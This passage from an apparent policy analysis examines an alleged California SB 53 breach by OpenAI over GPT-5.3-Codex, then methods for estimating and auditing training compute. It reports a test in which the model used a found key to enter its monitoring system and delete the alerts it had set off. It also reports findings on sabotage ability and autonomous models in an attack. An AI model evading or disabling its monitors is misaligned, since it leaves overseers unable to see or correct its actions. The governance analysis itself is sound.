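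Under SB 53, a developer that weakens its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, described the law as requiring little more than that a company choose a safety plan and be honest about it. An accuser can therefore use the law to hold a company to its existing promises, but not to make it adopt stronger ones.

### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

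OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. Sam Altman called it "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" under the Preparedness Framework, in a post quoted by Fortune (2026). In the system card, however, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold, but treated it as High because it could not rule this out.

Within days the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing the model without safeguards that its own framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The allegedly missing safeguards were meant to protect against misalignment, in which a model works against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving staff or sabotaging research. A model that is very good at hacking might be able to disable the systems that monitor it.

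The dispute comes down to a few passages in the two documents.

| Question | Framework, April 2025 | System card, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What does High cybersecurity capability require inside the company? | "Require safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" | OpenAI monitors internal use, but not in a way "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks" |
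| Does it matter whether the model can work alone for long periods? | The safeguards column sets no such condition. The neighbouring column describes a risk that arises "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | OpenAI intended to require the safeguards only when the two capabilities occur together |
| Can OpenAI measure that ability? | The framework lists long-range autonomy as an area for further research | OpenAI has no robust test and relies on substitutes such as TerminalBench |

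OpenAI conceded in the card that its monitoring was inadequate for this purpose because it was asynchronous, meaning it reviews the model's actions afterwards and cannot stop them. OpenAI also wrote that it had "recently realized" that the framework was ambiguous and could give the impression that High capability alone triggered the safeguards. It promised to state its intended meaning more clearly in future versions. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had shown no long-range autonomy on the substitute tests, that internal experts had confirmed this, and that OpenAI was confident it had complied with SB 53.

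Critics denied that the wording was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote that OpenAI seemed to be calling its criteria ambiguous rather than admit that it hadn't followed its plan or updated it before the release. Gallagher reports that two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, also found the language clear. The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not prove that the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor had already topped benchmarks for working unaided. The group also argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

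OpenAI's reading has some basis in the framework, under which staff choose safeguards by first identifying how a harm could occur. If the harm requires a model that can act alone for long periods, and this model can't, the safeguard has nothing to prevent. The requirement is also in a column headed "safeguard guidelines", which OpenAI could cite to argue that it is less binding than it looks. Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) had already argued, in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*, that the framework doesn't commit the company to any mitigation practice.

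The critics' reading fits the text better, though. OpenAI limited this safeguard to "large-scale internal deployment" in the safeguards column, so it could have written another condition there if it had meant one. The framework's entry on long-range autonomy also lists a misalignment safeguards report as the response whenever a model has High capability in any tracked category. (OpenAI could answer that the entry's heading is "potential response", and that it had already been treating earlier models as High in biology.) Finally, the framework gives "lack of autonomous capability" as one of the claims OpenAI can make to show that a misaligned model would be safe, so a lack of autonomy would be something to demonstrate in a safeguards report rather than a reason not to write one.

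### Whether the model could work alone

On the reading that favours OpenAI, the allegation succeeds only if GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. For this, the framework requires that a model be able to carry out a long sequence of actions, sufficient for something like a serious cyberattack, without human direction and using social engineering if needed.

The public evidence is mixed. OpenAI reports in the system card that the model solved 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, and says this suggests "improved long-horizon autonomy". But an attack counted as solved if the model succeeded just once in 16 attempts. In one exercise, the model found a key in a log, used it to enter the monitoring system and deleted the alerts it had set off. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation observed that the model was still making progress on difficult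 tasks after tens of hours.

But Irregular, a security company that tested the model for OpenAI, found that it completed none of the scenarios in a benchmark of multi-stage attacks. Irregular's *Model Evaluation* reported that the model often made partial progress but failed to keep its reasoning coherent across stages or adapt when an early assumption proved wrong. This is good evidence in OpenAI's favor, although a model that fails in one test setting might succeed in another.

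OpenAI also handled its two uncertainties differently. It could not rule out High cybersecurity capability, so it assumed the model had it. It could not properly measure long-range autonomy either, but there it relied on the lack of evidence that the model had it. OpenAI says in its framework that it regards any one-time test of a frontier model as a lower bound on what the model can do. Apollo Research, another outside tester, warned that the model's growing skill at sabotage might reduce confidence in safety arguments that rest mainly on what a model cannot do. Apollo had told the model to commit the sabotage, so its result concerns the model's ability and not its inclination.

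This makes OpenAI's conclusion look less cautious than the rest of its card, but it doesn't show that the conclusion was false, so an accuser with the burden of proof would need more evidence.

### What the documents settled

By the middle of February, neither side had reason to dispute these facts:

- OpenAI was treating the model as High in cybersecurity.
- Its staff were using the model internally.
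- By its own account, its monitoring of that use fell short of what a safeguards report on internal deployment would need.
- It had no robust test of long-range autonomy.
- It had not revised the relevant wording before the release.

Other points turned on interpretation:

- whether High cybersecurity capability alone triggers the misalignment safeguards
- whether something that OpenAI "requires" under the heading "guidelines" binds it
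- whether treating a model as High out of caution has the same consequences as finding that it is High.

Only internal records could settle the rest:

- how many people and automated jobs used the model, and so whether the deployment was "large-scale"
- when that use began, since SB 53 did not apply before January
- what the substitute tests showed, and what OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that reviews such results, concluded before the release
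- whether OpenAI had other misalignment safeguards that it did not describe
- when staff noticed the ambiguity, and how they had read the clause until then.

OpenAI's answer to the accusation is better evidence about the other safeguards than any gap in the card. If OpenAI had the safeguards, it could have ended the argument by saying so. Instead, it argued that it didn't need them. It probably lacked them, though it might also have argued this way to avoid accepting the critics' reading for future models.

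Internal messages about the clause would matter most to an allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its compliance. If staff had always understood the clause as OpenAI now reads it, the company probably made its statement in good faith. If they had planned for the safeguards and dropped them as the release date approached, OpenAI's claim to have recently discovered an ambiguity would be hard to believe. California may already hold one relevant document, because any assessment OpenAI made of catastrophic risk from internal use early in 2026 should appear in a summary to the Office of Emergency Services.

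SB 53 penalises a developer for failing to follow its "frontier AI framework", so the accuser also has to show that the Preparedness Framework had that status in February. The statements that Nolan reported are some evidence that it did, because OpenAI defended its compliance by arguing about the wording and did not claim that another document applied. A dated copy of OpenAI's website, where the law requires the framework to appear, would be better proof.

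### What has happened since

That element became harder to prove for later models. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a separate document for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it names as its framework under the California law. OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. The new document does not repeat the clause on misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. It says more generally that OpenAI will not deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels, and it covers internal deployment only "in some cases".

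Since then, proving a breach of the Preparedness Framework has not necessarily meant proving a breach of SB 53. Anthropic also separated its legal document from its voluntary policy before the law took effect, according to Gallagher, who considers the legal document much thinner. SB 53's ban on misleading statements may still help an accuser, because it covers what a developer says about managing catastrophic risk in any document.

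The attack on Hugging Face in July revived the argument. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6, one of the models involved, as High in cybersecurity, and the models reportedly operated on their own for days. They therefore seemed to combine high capability with long-range autonomy, the condition OpenAI had insisted on in February. Johnston asked where the safeguards were (Nolan 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines*). That is a fair question about the July models, but their behavior can't show what an older model could do in February. Even for July, an accuser would need to establish that OpenAI had deployed the models internally on a large scale, since the attack began in a test environment.

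Several experts went further and told Nolan that the models had reached the framework's top level, Critical, at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. The framework's wording again made this hard to prove. One route to Critical requires a model to develop working exploits for unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and Johnston acknowledged that the attack might not have shown this. The other requires a model to devise and carry out new attack strategies against well-defended targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. In August it announced that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical safety threshold and that it had paused some internal work on it, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.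 The same month, it asked California to extend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing.

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. In August it announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and on 29 September it served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to the office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The office said it was also monitoring the wider AI industry's compliance with California law. The state's November lawsuit over the attack alleges a public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

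No authority has announced a finding on GPT-5.3-Codex. This doesn't mean California has cleared OpenAI, since the Attorney General's office also wouldn't have announced a finding if it were still investigating.

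## Estimating a training run's compute from outside

Few developers state how much compute they used to train a model, so published documents rarely show whether a developer kept to a compute cap. When the figure is missing, outsiders have to estimate it. One standard method uses the size of the model and its training data, and the other uses the number of chips and how long they ran.

### Working from the model

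For a language model, the training compute C is roughly

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, counting a token again each time the model rereads it. Processing one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many again, or 4N.

Meta reported that Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Erben and colleagues compared this with a detailed calculation that allows for the length of the training texts, and the formula's result was about 6% lower than the detailed figure of 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP.

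The estimate can still be badly wrong. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token (a design called mixture of experts), and for these N must be the number in use. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 100 billion for each token, setting N to a trillion makes the estimate ten times too high. Units can also differ. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI compute, counts a multiplication and addition done together as two operations in its methods guide, *Estimation*. A developer that counts them as one will report half the total for the same run.

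Developers of closed models usually keep the number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D) secret. Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so if an outsider's guess at each could be off by a factor of two, the compute estimate could be off by a factor of four.

Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's training compute from its benchmark scores. It collects scores for models whose compute is known, fits a curve of score against compute for each benchmark, and reads off the compute that would normally produce the scores of the model in question. Epoch AI used this method to estimate that Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus was trained with 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP, and it labels that estimate "low-precision".

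A model's abilities are poor evidence against a developer with unusually good training methods, because the developer will seem to have used more compute than it did. OpenAI's GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, yet Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concluded that it probably took less compute to train. Someone who inferred compute from ability would probably have ranked the two models in the wrong order. Epoch AI tries to reduce this problem by fitting its curves to models of similar efficiency, but an outsider may not know how efficient a secretive developer has become.

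### Working from the chips

The other formula is

$$C = n \times p \times u \times t$$

where n is the number of chips, p is the peak speed of each chip in operations per second, u is utilisation (the fraction of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice) and t is the length of the run in seconds. Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it can, because outsiders usually have to assume a value for u. For closed models, though, chips leave more evidence behind than parameters do.

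*Peak speed* comes from the manufacturer's data sheet, but an outsider who picks the wrong line can be out by a factor of four. For Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, the peak is about 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers. Using 8-bit numbers doubles it, and Nvidia's data sheets usually quote a figure for "sparse" calculations that doubles it again. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data-centre database assumes that most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers without sparsity, but developers don't always say which number format they used.

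*Utilisation* falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Epoch AI gives a typical range of 30–50% for large training runs, and Erben and colleagues give 20–60%. An outsider can rarely observe utilisation, so usually has to estimate it from similar models.

*Duration* is usually two to four months for leading models, according to Erben and colleagues. A company may reveal when a cluster opened, which is the earliest that training could have started there, or when a model finished training. If the finish date isn't known, the model's release date is the latest it could be, but training may have ended months earlier to allow for testing.

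The *number of chips* is sometimes public because companies like to publicize the size of their clusters. When it isn't, outsiders can estimate it from the building that houses the chips.

### Counting chips from satellite images, power and sales

AI chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and most large AI data centres have cooling equipment that is visible from above. Epoch AI buys satellite images, identifies the type of cooling, and counts the units and their fans. It estimates the cooling capacity from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products, then uses that capacity to estimate the power available to the computers.

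Dividing the electricity available for computing by the power each chip needs gives an estimate of how many chips a site can run. An H100 draws up to 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.82 to account for the rest of the server and by 1.14 for other computing equipment, which comes to about 1.45 kilowatts per chip. A site with 145 megawatts available for computing could therefore run about 100,000 H100s.

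At a Google data centre in Omaha, Epoch AI's analysts saw seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch AI expects its estimates of computing power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, but this accuracy depends on identifying the equipment correctly. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, so the model doesn't cover them.

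Permits provide a check on power estimates. Local authorities regulate the diesel generators that data centres keep for power cuts, so a permit often lists the number of generators and the power each supplies. Their total is often close to the site's peak demand, though some of the largest sites have much less backup. Epoch AI had six estimates of the total power of each building at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which serves OpenAI, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts.

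Sales figures help identify the chips inside a data centre. For example, if Microsoft opened a data centre in the spring of 2025, Epoch AI assumes it contains the Nvidia chips Microsoft was buying a quarter earlier. Most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* extend by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, and delivered chips may not be installed yet. The estimates can also change a lot when a company releases better information. In March 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after Amazon disclosed volumes, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*.

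### A worked estimate

Suppose a developer promised to keep each training run below 2 × 10^26 FLOP. An outsider believes that it trained a model on 100,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, at 40% utilisation for 90 days. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so

$$C = 10^5 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 7.8 \times 10^6 \approx 3.1 \times 10^{26}$$

This estimate is 55% above the cap, but each input is uncertain. Suppose the outsider is 90% confident that the number of chips is right to within a factor of 1.5, utilisation to within 1.35 and duration to within 1.6. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the 90% range for the total is about a factor of two either way, or 1.6 × 10^26 to 6.2 × 10^26.

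Because the inputs multiply, it is natural to treat the error as lognormal, which makes the true figure as likely to be double the estimate as half of it. If the 90% range is a factor of r either way, the chance that the run exceeded a cap K is

$$P(C > K) = \Phi\left(\frac{1.645 \times \ln(\hat{C}/K)}{\ln r}\right)$$

where Ĉ is the central estimate and Φ(z) is the share of a normal bell curve that lies below z standard deviations. With r = 2, the expression in brackets is about 1.05 and the chance is 85%.

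Better information about an input narrows the range, but it can also move the central estimate.

| What the outsider learns | Central estimate (10^26 FLOP) | 90% range, either way | Chance of exceeding 2 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 3.1 | 2.0 times | 85% |
| Utilisation was 40% | 3.1 | 1.9 times | 88% |
| The run lasted 90 days | 3.1 | 1.7 times | 93% |
| Both of these | 3.1 | 1.5 times | 96% |
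| Utilisation was 30% | 2.3 | 1.9 times | 66% |
| The run lasted 60 days | 2.1 | 1.7 times | 55% |

The run's duration matters more than utilisation here only because the outsider was initially less sure of it. A thirty-day difference in duration is enough to turn a fairly strong case into one that is about as likely to be wrong as right.

Outside estimates of a well-studied model's training compute can realistically be accurate to within a factor of two. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI estimated a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s and a run of 90 to 165 days, each with 80% confidence. At 40% utilisation and the 16-bit peak speed, the middle of those ranges gives about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP, with a 90% range of roughly a factor of two either way. On those assumptions, there is about a 98% chance that GPT-4.5 took more than 10^26 FLOP but only about a 75% chance that it took more than 2 × 10^26, so the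 same evidence could nearly prove a breach of a cap set at the lower figure but only weakly support a breach of one set at the higher figure.

### How far to trust the range

Epoch AI gives each model in its database a confidence label that stands for a 90% range, and most of these ranges are wider than a factor of two. In the worked example, the central estimate of 3.1 × 10^26 would support quite different conclusions depending on the label.

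| Label | 90% range, either way | Typical basis | Chance of exceeding 2 × 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | The developer reported the details, or only utilisation is missing | 75% |
| Likely | 10 times | Several details are ambiguous | 62% |
| Speculative | 31 times | Credible guesses at the hardware and duration | 58% |

Epoch AI's label reflects the least certain of a model's compute, parameters and dataset size, so the compute figure may be more certain than the label suggests. But Epoch AI labeled GPT-4 speculative because the compute estimate itself had to rely on second-hand reports about the hardware and the length of the run.

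Even a narrow range can be wrong if the outsider has misunderstood how the training was done. Meta announced in late 2024 that it had a cluster of 100,000 H100s for training frontier models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) points out that Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest training run Meta disclosed in 2025, used 32,000. An outsider who counted the chips in the cluster perfectly but assumed that Behemoth used all of them would have estimated about three times the true figure.

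This kind of error is easy to leave out of the calculation. In the worked example, suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the developer split its 100,000 chips equally between two models. Assuming the two runs were identical, the chance that either model exceeded the cap falls from 85% to about 74%.

xAI's Grok 4 illustrates how much can depend on a developer's own remarks. Epoch AI estimated that training it took 246 million H100-hours, using what it knew about Grok 3 and assumptions about how much xAI had scaled up. It warned that xAI's statements were often vague and that the uncertainty was significant. Epoch AI also puts the run at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the largest it knows of. For both figures to be right, each chip must have averaged about 5.6 × 10^14 operations a second. That is 57% of an H100's 16-bit peak, which would be unusually high, or 29% of its 8-bit peak, which would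 be unremarkable. Without knowing the number format, an outsider can't tell whether the two figures fit together.

### Why capacity doesn't show use

The size of a data centre limits how much training could have happened there, which can be enough to clear a small developer. At 50% utilisation, 10,000 H100s running all year would perform about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, so a developer with no other chips could not have exceeded a cap of 2 × 10^26 that year.

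A large developer's total computing capacity puts an upper limit on a run's compute that is far too high to be useful. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had capacity equivalent to 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. At the speeds in the worked example, a fleet of that size could perform 2 × 10^26 operations in less than four days. Nobody would use the whole fleet for one run, but OpenAI's total capacity is still almost no help in determining whether it kept any one run under the cap.

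Most of a developer's computing capacity goes to work other than final training runs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that the final training runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. The figures for two Chinese developers were 12.3% for Z.ai and 22.6% for MiniMax. Experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models took much of the rest. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so the final runs' share of operations was probably somewhat higher than their share of spending.

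Outsiders may not know which developer is using a data centre. Epoch AI estimates in *Google Omaha* that the site's chips are equivalent to 199,000 H100s, but marks Google DeepMind's use of them as "speculative". Cloud companies often keep their rental agreements secret, and a tenant can change without any visible change to the building. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre near Memphis that xAI had used to train its own models. Anyone who kept attributing its chips to xAI would have counted Anthropic's compute as xAI's.

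Estimates of a company's total compute can also rest on sources with a stake in the answer. Epoch AI's main evidence for Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 is a memo in which OpenAI, a rival, told investors that Anthropic had about 1.4 gigawatts, roughly three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. Reported spending on cloud compute suggested a much lower ratio, 42% for the year. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year could explain the gap, and Epoch AI widened the range of its estimate to allow for bias in the memo.

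### Reinforcement learning and multiple sites

Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for everything afterwards, according to Epoch AI. An outsider could ignore the later stages with little error in the estimate. Reinforcement learning has since become a much larger part of training, and its compute is difficult to estimate by either method.

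The formula 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, no longer works on its own when training includes reinforcement learning, because the model generates many attempts at each task and may learn from only some of them. Generating a token takes about 2N operations and learning from one takes about 6N, so an outsider needs both token counts, and developers seldom publish either.

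The chip formula requires an estimate of utilisation, which is uncertain. Denain and Wu assumed 15–35% for pretraining on the chips available to Chinese developers. For reinforcement learning, they give 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. If the developer in the worked example spent another 90 days on reinforcement learning with the same chips, this would add between 0.08 × 10^26 FLOP (at 1% utilisation) and 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP (at 20%). The higher figure would raise the central estimate from 3.1 × 10^26 to 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP. This addition matters only if the cap is worded to include reinforcement learning.

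Developers' disclosures about reinforcement learning may not help much. xAI said it used ten times as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as for Grok 3, as Palazzolo reported in *Why xAI Spent So Much on Reinforcement Learning*. An outsider can calculate the amount used for Grok 4 from this ratio only if they know the amount used for Grok 3.

If a developer spreads a run across several sites, an outsider also has to find them all. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect advances in distributed training to let many data centres act as one. The 100,000 chips in the worked example could be split among 20 buildings, with 5,000 in each. If they were H100s, each building's computers would need only about 7 megawatts. Epoch AI says it may miss many sites below 100 megawatts. It estimated that its database covered 46%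 of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December 2026, with a 90% range of 30–79%.

Scher and Thiergart argue that developers will probably keep training in a few large data centres if nothing restricts them, but that anyone cheating on a ban would try to hide the work, perhaps by distributing it widely. Satellite evidence may therefore be less reliable under a strict cap than it looks now. They recommend that governments focus on tracking chips from the factory onwards, since few companies make them. Tracking them would take inspections or new hardware, so a campaign group couldn't do it alone.

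### What an estimate can justify

An 85% chance that a developer exceeded its cap satisfies the usual civil standard of proof if the court accepts the estimate. But the estimate depends on the ranges used to calculate it, and most of those are an analyst's judgement. A court could reasonably hesitate to find a breach based on an assumed utilisation and a guessed start date when the developer has records of both.

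An estimate is much more persuasive the further it is from the cap. For a 95% chance that the run was over the cap, the central estimate has to exceed the cap by the same factor that the 90% range extends in either direction. If that factor is two and the cap is 2 × 10^26, the estimate has to be at least 4 × 10^26. With Epoch AI's "confident" range, which is a factor of three, it has to be at least 6 × 10^26. An estimate of 2.1 × 10^26 would be close to useless as proof even with the narrower range, since the chance of a breach would be only about 55%. An outside estimate of 1.9 × 10^26 would be just as weak as evidence in the developer's defence.

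Asking a question or ordering an audit requires much less certainty than imposing a penalty, because a mistake only takes up some of the developer's time and makes it disclose some information. The worked estimate would easily justify asking the developer for the run's start and end dates, the number of chips and the number format. The dates are the best place to start, since duration was the least certain input. If the developer replies that the run lasted only 60 days, the chance of a breach falls to 55%, and the accuser needs someone with access to the training logs to check the reply.

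## Auditing a developer's own compute records

A training log can show when a run began, how many chips it used and when it ended, all of which outsiders can only estimate. But the developer keeps the log, so an auditor has to check that it is accurate and covers every chip. In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and wants developers to slow down, published a detailed plan for this. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that developers regularly publish verified compute allocation disclosures, the audited reports that would have helped with OpenAI's 20% pledge. It then proposes a cap on the share of compute that goes to capabilities research.

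### From a log to a published figure

The developer first records every job on its chips in one database. Each entry lists the GPU-hours, chip type and time window, along with other details that depend on the kind of work.

| Kind of work | Who ran it | What else the entry contains |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | The job's owner | Code and datasets, jobs and AI agents that it started, any agent that started it |
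| Serving customers | The customer's account or access key | Model, number of tokens, whether the output feeds into training, usually the transcript |
| The developer's own use of its models | An internal access key | The same, plus any research jobs launched |
| Monitoring | The job's owner | Model, number of tokens, which work it monitors, usually the transcript |

The links between jobs matter because AI agents can now start research jobs themselves. If an entry shows 10,000 GPU-hours for a coding assistant, an auditor can follow the links to see whether the assistant was repairing the payroll system or running training experiments. The developer keeps no transcripts for customers with "zero data retention" arrangements.

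The developer then converts its chips to a common unit, such as the equivalent number of H100s. Suppose it runs 100,000 H100s for customers and 50,000 newer chips for research. Research uses a third of the GPU-hours, but half of the compute if one newer chip counts as two H100s, and 56% if it counts as two and a half. No single ratio is right for all work, since a new chip may be three times as fast as an H100 at one task and only twice as fast at another. Dean and Larsen propose that developers publish their ratios, which would let others redo the calculation.

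Next, AI classifiers and human staff sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. The developer also estimates its idle compute: spare chips kept in case others fail, chips that are out of service, and new racks that aren't yet in use. Whoever sets a cap has to specify whether the total includes idle chips, because if 7% of compute is idle, 20% of all compute is 21.5% of the compute in use.

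Dean and Larsen give two example disclosures, one without a cap and one with a cap of 20%.

| Use | No cap | 20% cap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the output feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Serving customers, other | 19% | 51% |
| Classifiers that look for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

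The top two rows together make up the capabilities share, which is 66% without the cap and 20% with it.

The developer might publish these figures every two weeks. Each disclosure would also explain the method, estimate the error and describe a random sample of perhaps 30 projects the developer labelled as non-capabilities work. An outside auditor would verify each disclosure. Dean and Larsen also want it to list any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, so the auditor would have to start work before publication.

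### Visible compute and missing compute

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides the auditor's job into two tasks. The auditor has to verify that the compute it can see was used as the developer claims, and that the developer isn't using any other compute. Completing either task doesn't complete the other. For example, an auditor could read the code of every job in the database and still not know about a data centre that the database omits.

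It makes sense to start looking for missing compute by counting the developer's chips. Suppose purchase records and rental contracts show that a developer had 100,000 chips for a fortnight (336 hours). The database should then account for 33.6 million GPU-hours, including idle time. If it accounts for only 31.6 million, the gap equals about 6,000 chips running for the whole fortnight. Some chips may have arrived late or gone back for repair, and the developer should have paperwork to show this.

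An auditor has several records to compare, and each has a different weakness.

- *Chip purchases* show what the developer owns. As Epoch AI points out, some developers mainly use chips that they rent from other companies, so a list of purchases can miss most of their compute.
- *Cloud invoices* show what the developer rents. The auditor can ask the cloud company to confirm them, but first has to know which cloud companies to ask. The developer's payment records may reveal others.
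- *Power readings* help to check claims about idle chips, because a busy chip draws much more electricity than an idle one. They don't show what a busy chip was working on.
- *Scheduler logs* come from the software that assigns jobs to chips. They can reveal jobs that someone left out of the audit database, although the same company controls both.
- *Interviews* can reveal what a project was for. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project thought that interviews and protection for whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties for lying were harsh, but it preferred auditors with extensive access inside the company.

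A cloud company's invoice is better corroboration than another log from the developer, because its errors are more likely to be independent of those in the developer's records. An auditor who suspects that the developer has altered all its records consistently needs measurements from the hardware.

Under the grading scheme in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), auditors at the lower levels assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. To detect undisclosed major training runs, an audit must reach the "high assurance" level and have adequate compute accounting. A clean report from an audit below that level is therefore weak evidence that no hidden run took place.

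### Which research counts as capabilities work

Dean and Larsen count work as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also improves safety. This clearly covers training more capable models, experimenting with better algorithms and preparing training data. They concede that the line is hard to define and that there are many edge cases. A project with a very small positive effect seems to fit both definitions, because they define non-capabilities research as having "minimal" effects on capabilities.

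A loose definition of capabilities research may be good enough for slowing AI down, as long as developers can't get large capability gains from work under another label. It is less help to an accuser who has to show that a developer put a particular project in the wrong category. Suppose researchers train a model to stop cheating on programming tasks. The model becomes more honest and probably also a better programmer, so the project could fit either category. If the developer reports 17% of its compute for capabilities and 11% for other research, reclassifying a third of the other research as capabilities would raise the capabilities share to 20.7%, just over a 20% cap.

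An earlier proposal from the same group, the AI Futures Project, would avoid some of these arguments. *How to pace the US frontier* expected most research to mix safety and capabilities work, and thought that a regulator would struggle to separate them because the developer knows so much more. It suggested making developers publish the code and results of whatever they count as safety research, with limited exceptions. A developer that used this compute for capabilities work would then fund the work alone but share the benefit with its rivals. The auditor would mainly have to check that the developer had published the work, which is much easier than judging its purpose. However, researchers might keep the company's best methods out of their safety experiments to avoid leaking them, which would make the experiments less useful.

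Even if a developer labels its compute correctly, a cap may not slow progress by the intended amount. The AI Futures Project's modelling assumed that developers would spend 25% of their compute on published safety research, and that this would advance capabilities as much as spending another 5% on capabilities research. Using an economic model, Gan (2026) found in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that a regulator loses little by fixing the shares of compute in advance, unless safety work also advances capabilities. But a developer has still kept its promise if it stays under the cap and its safety research happens to produce a better model.

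### What a sample of projects can catch

An auditor may not have time to read every project, which is why the random sample matters. Dean and Larsen would sample in proportion to compute, so a project that uses twice as many GPU-hours is twice as likely to come up. If the developer has misclassified a fraction m of the compute in the sampled category, the chance that n independent picks include at least one misclassified project is

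$$1 - (1-m)^n$$

If the developer has misclassified 5% of its records, a random sample of 30 has about a 79% chance (1 − 0.95^30) of including at least one of them. The chance would be 26% if 1% were misclassified and 96% if 10% were. A second sample of 30 two weeks later would raise the 79% to 95% if the misclassification continued at the same rate.

The auditor also has to recognise that the project is misclassified. If the auditor does so only half the time, the 79% falls to 53%. The developer writes the project descriptions, so an auditor who reads the underlying code will probably do better than one who relies on them.

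These percentages are shares of the sampled category, not of all the company's compute. In the example with a 20% cap, non-capabilities research takes 11% of the total, so 5% of that research is about half a percent of the company's compute. To hide 6% of the company's compute there, the developer would have to misclassify more than half of the category, and a sample of 30 would almost certainly include some of it. Sampling therefore protects well against large-scale misuse of the research label. But a sample of research projects can't reveal capabilities work that the developer has recorded as customer service or idle time, or hasn't recorded at all.

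Finding a misclassified project also doesn't prove that the developer exceeded the cap. If 3 of the 30 projects are in the wrong category, the best estimate is that 10% of the category's compute is misclassified, with a 95% range of roughly 2% to 27%. Even 27% would add only 2.9 percentage points to the capabilities share, so a developer that reported 17% would still be just under 20%.

### The 6% error figure

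Dean and Larsen don't consider their basic scheme robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a cap would give developers a strong reason to cheat. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant pressure to cheat. This figure is a forecast, since no developer has yet gone through such an audit. An ordinary audit of a developer's logs, without those measures, could be much less accurate.

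Some errors would be honest, such as missing entries, poor conversion ratios and wrong guesses about idle time. Honest labelling mistakes can partly cancel out over hundreds of projects, but deliberate ones would nearly all understate the capabilities share. Dean and Larsen worry most about capabilities work that is done on other companies' chips or mislabelled. They note that both can happen without explicit deception, for example when staff with a target to meet interpret the rules generously.

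An error of "about 6%" could mean six percentage points of the company's total compute or 6% of the reported share. Which interpretation is correct greatly affects what a report can prove about a 20% cap.

| Reported capabilities share | True share, if the error is six percentage points | True share, if the error is 6% of the reported figure |
|---|---|---|
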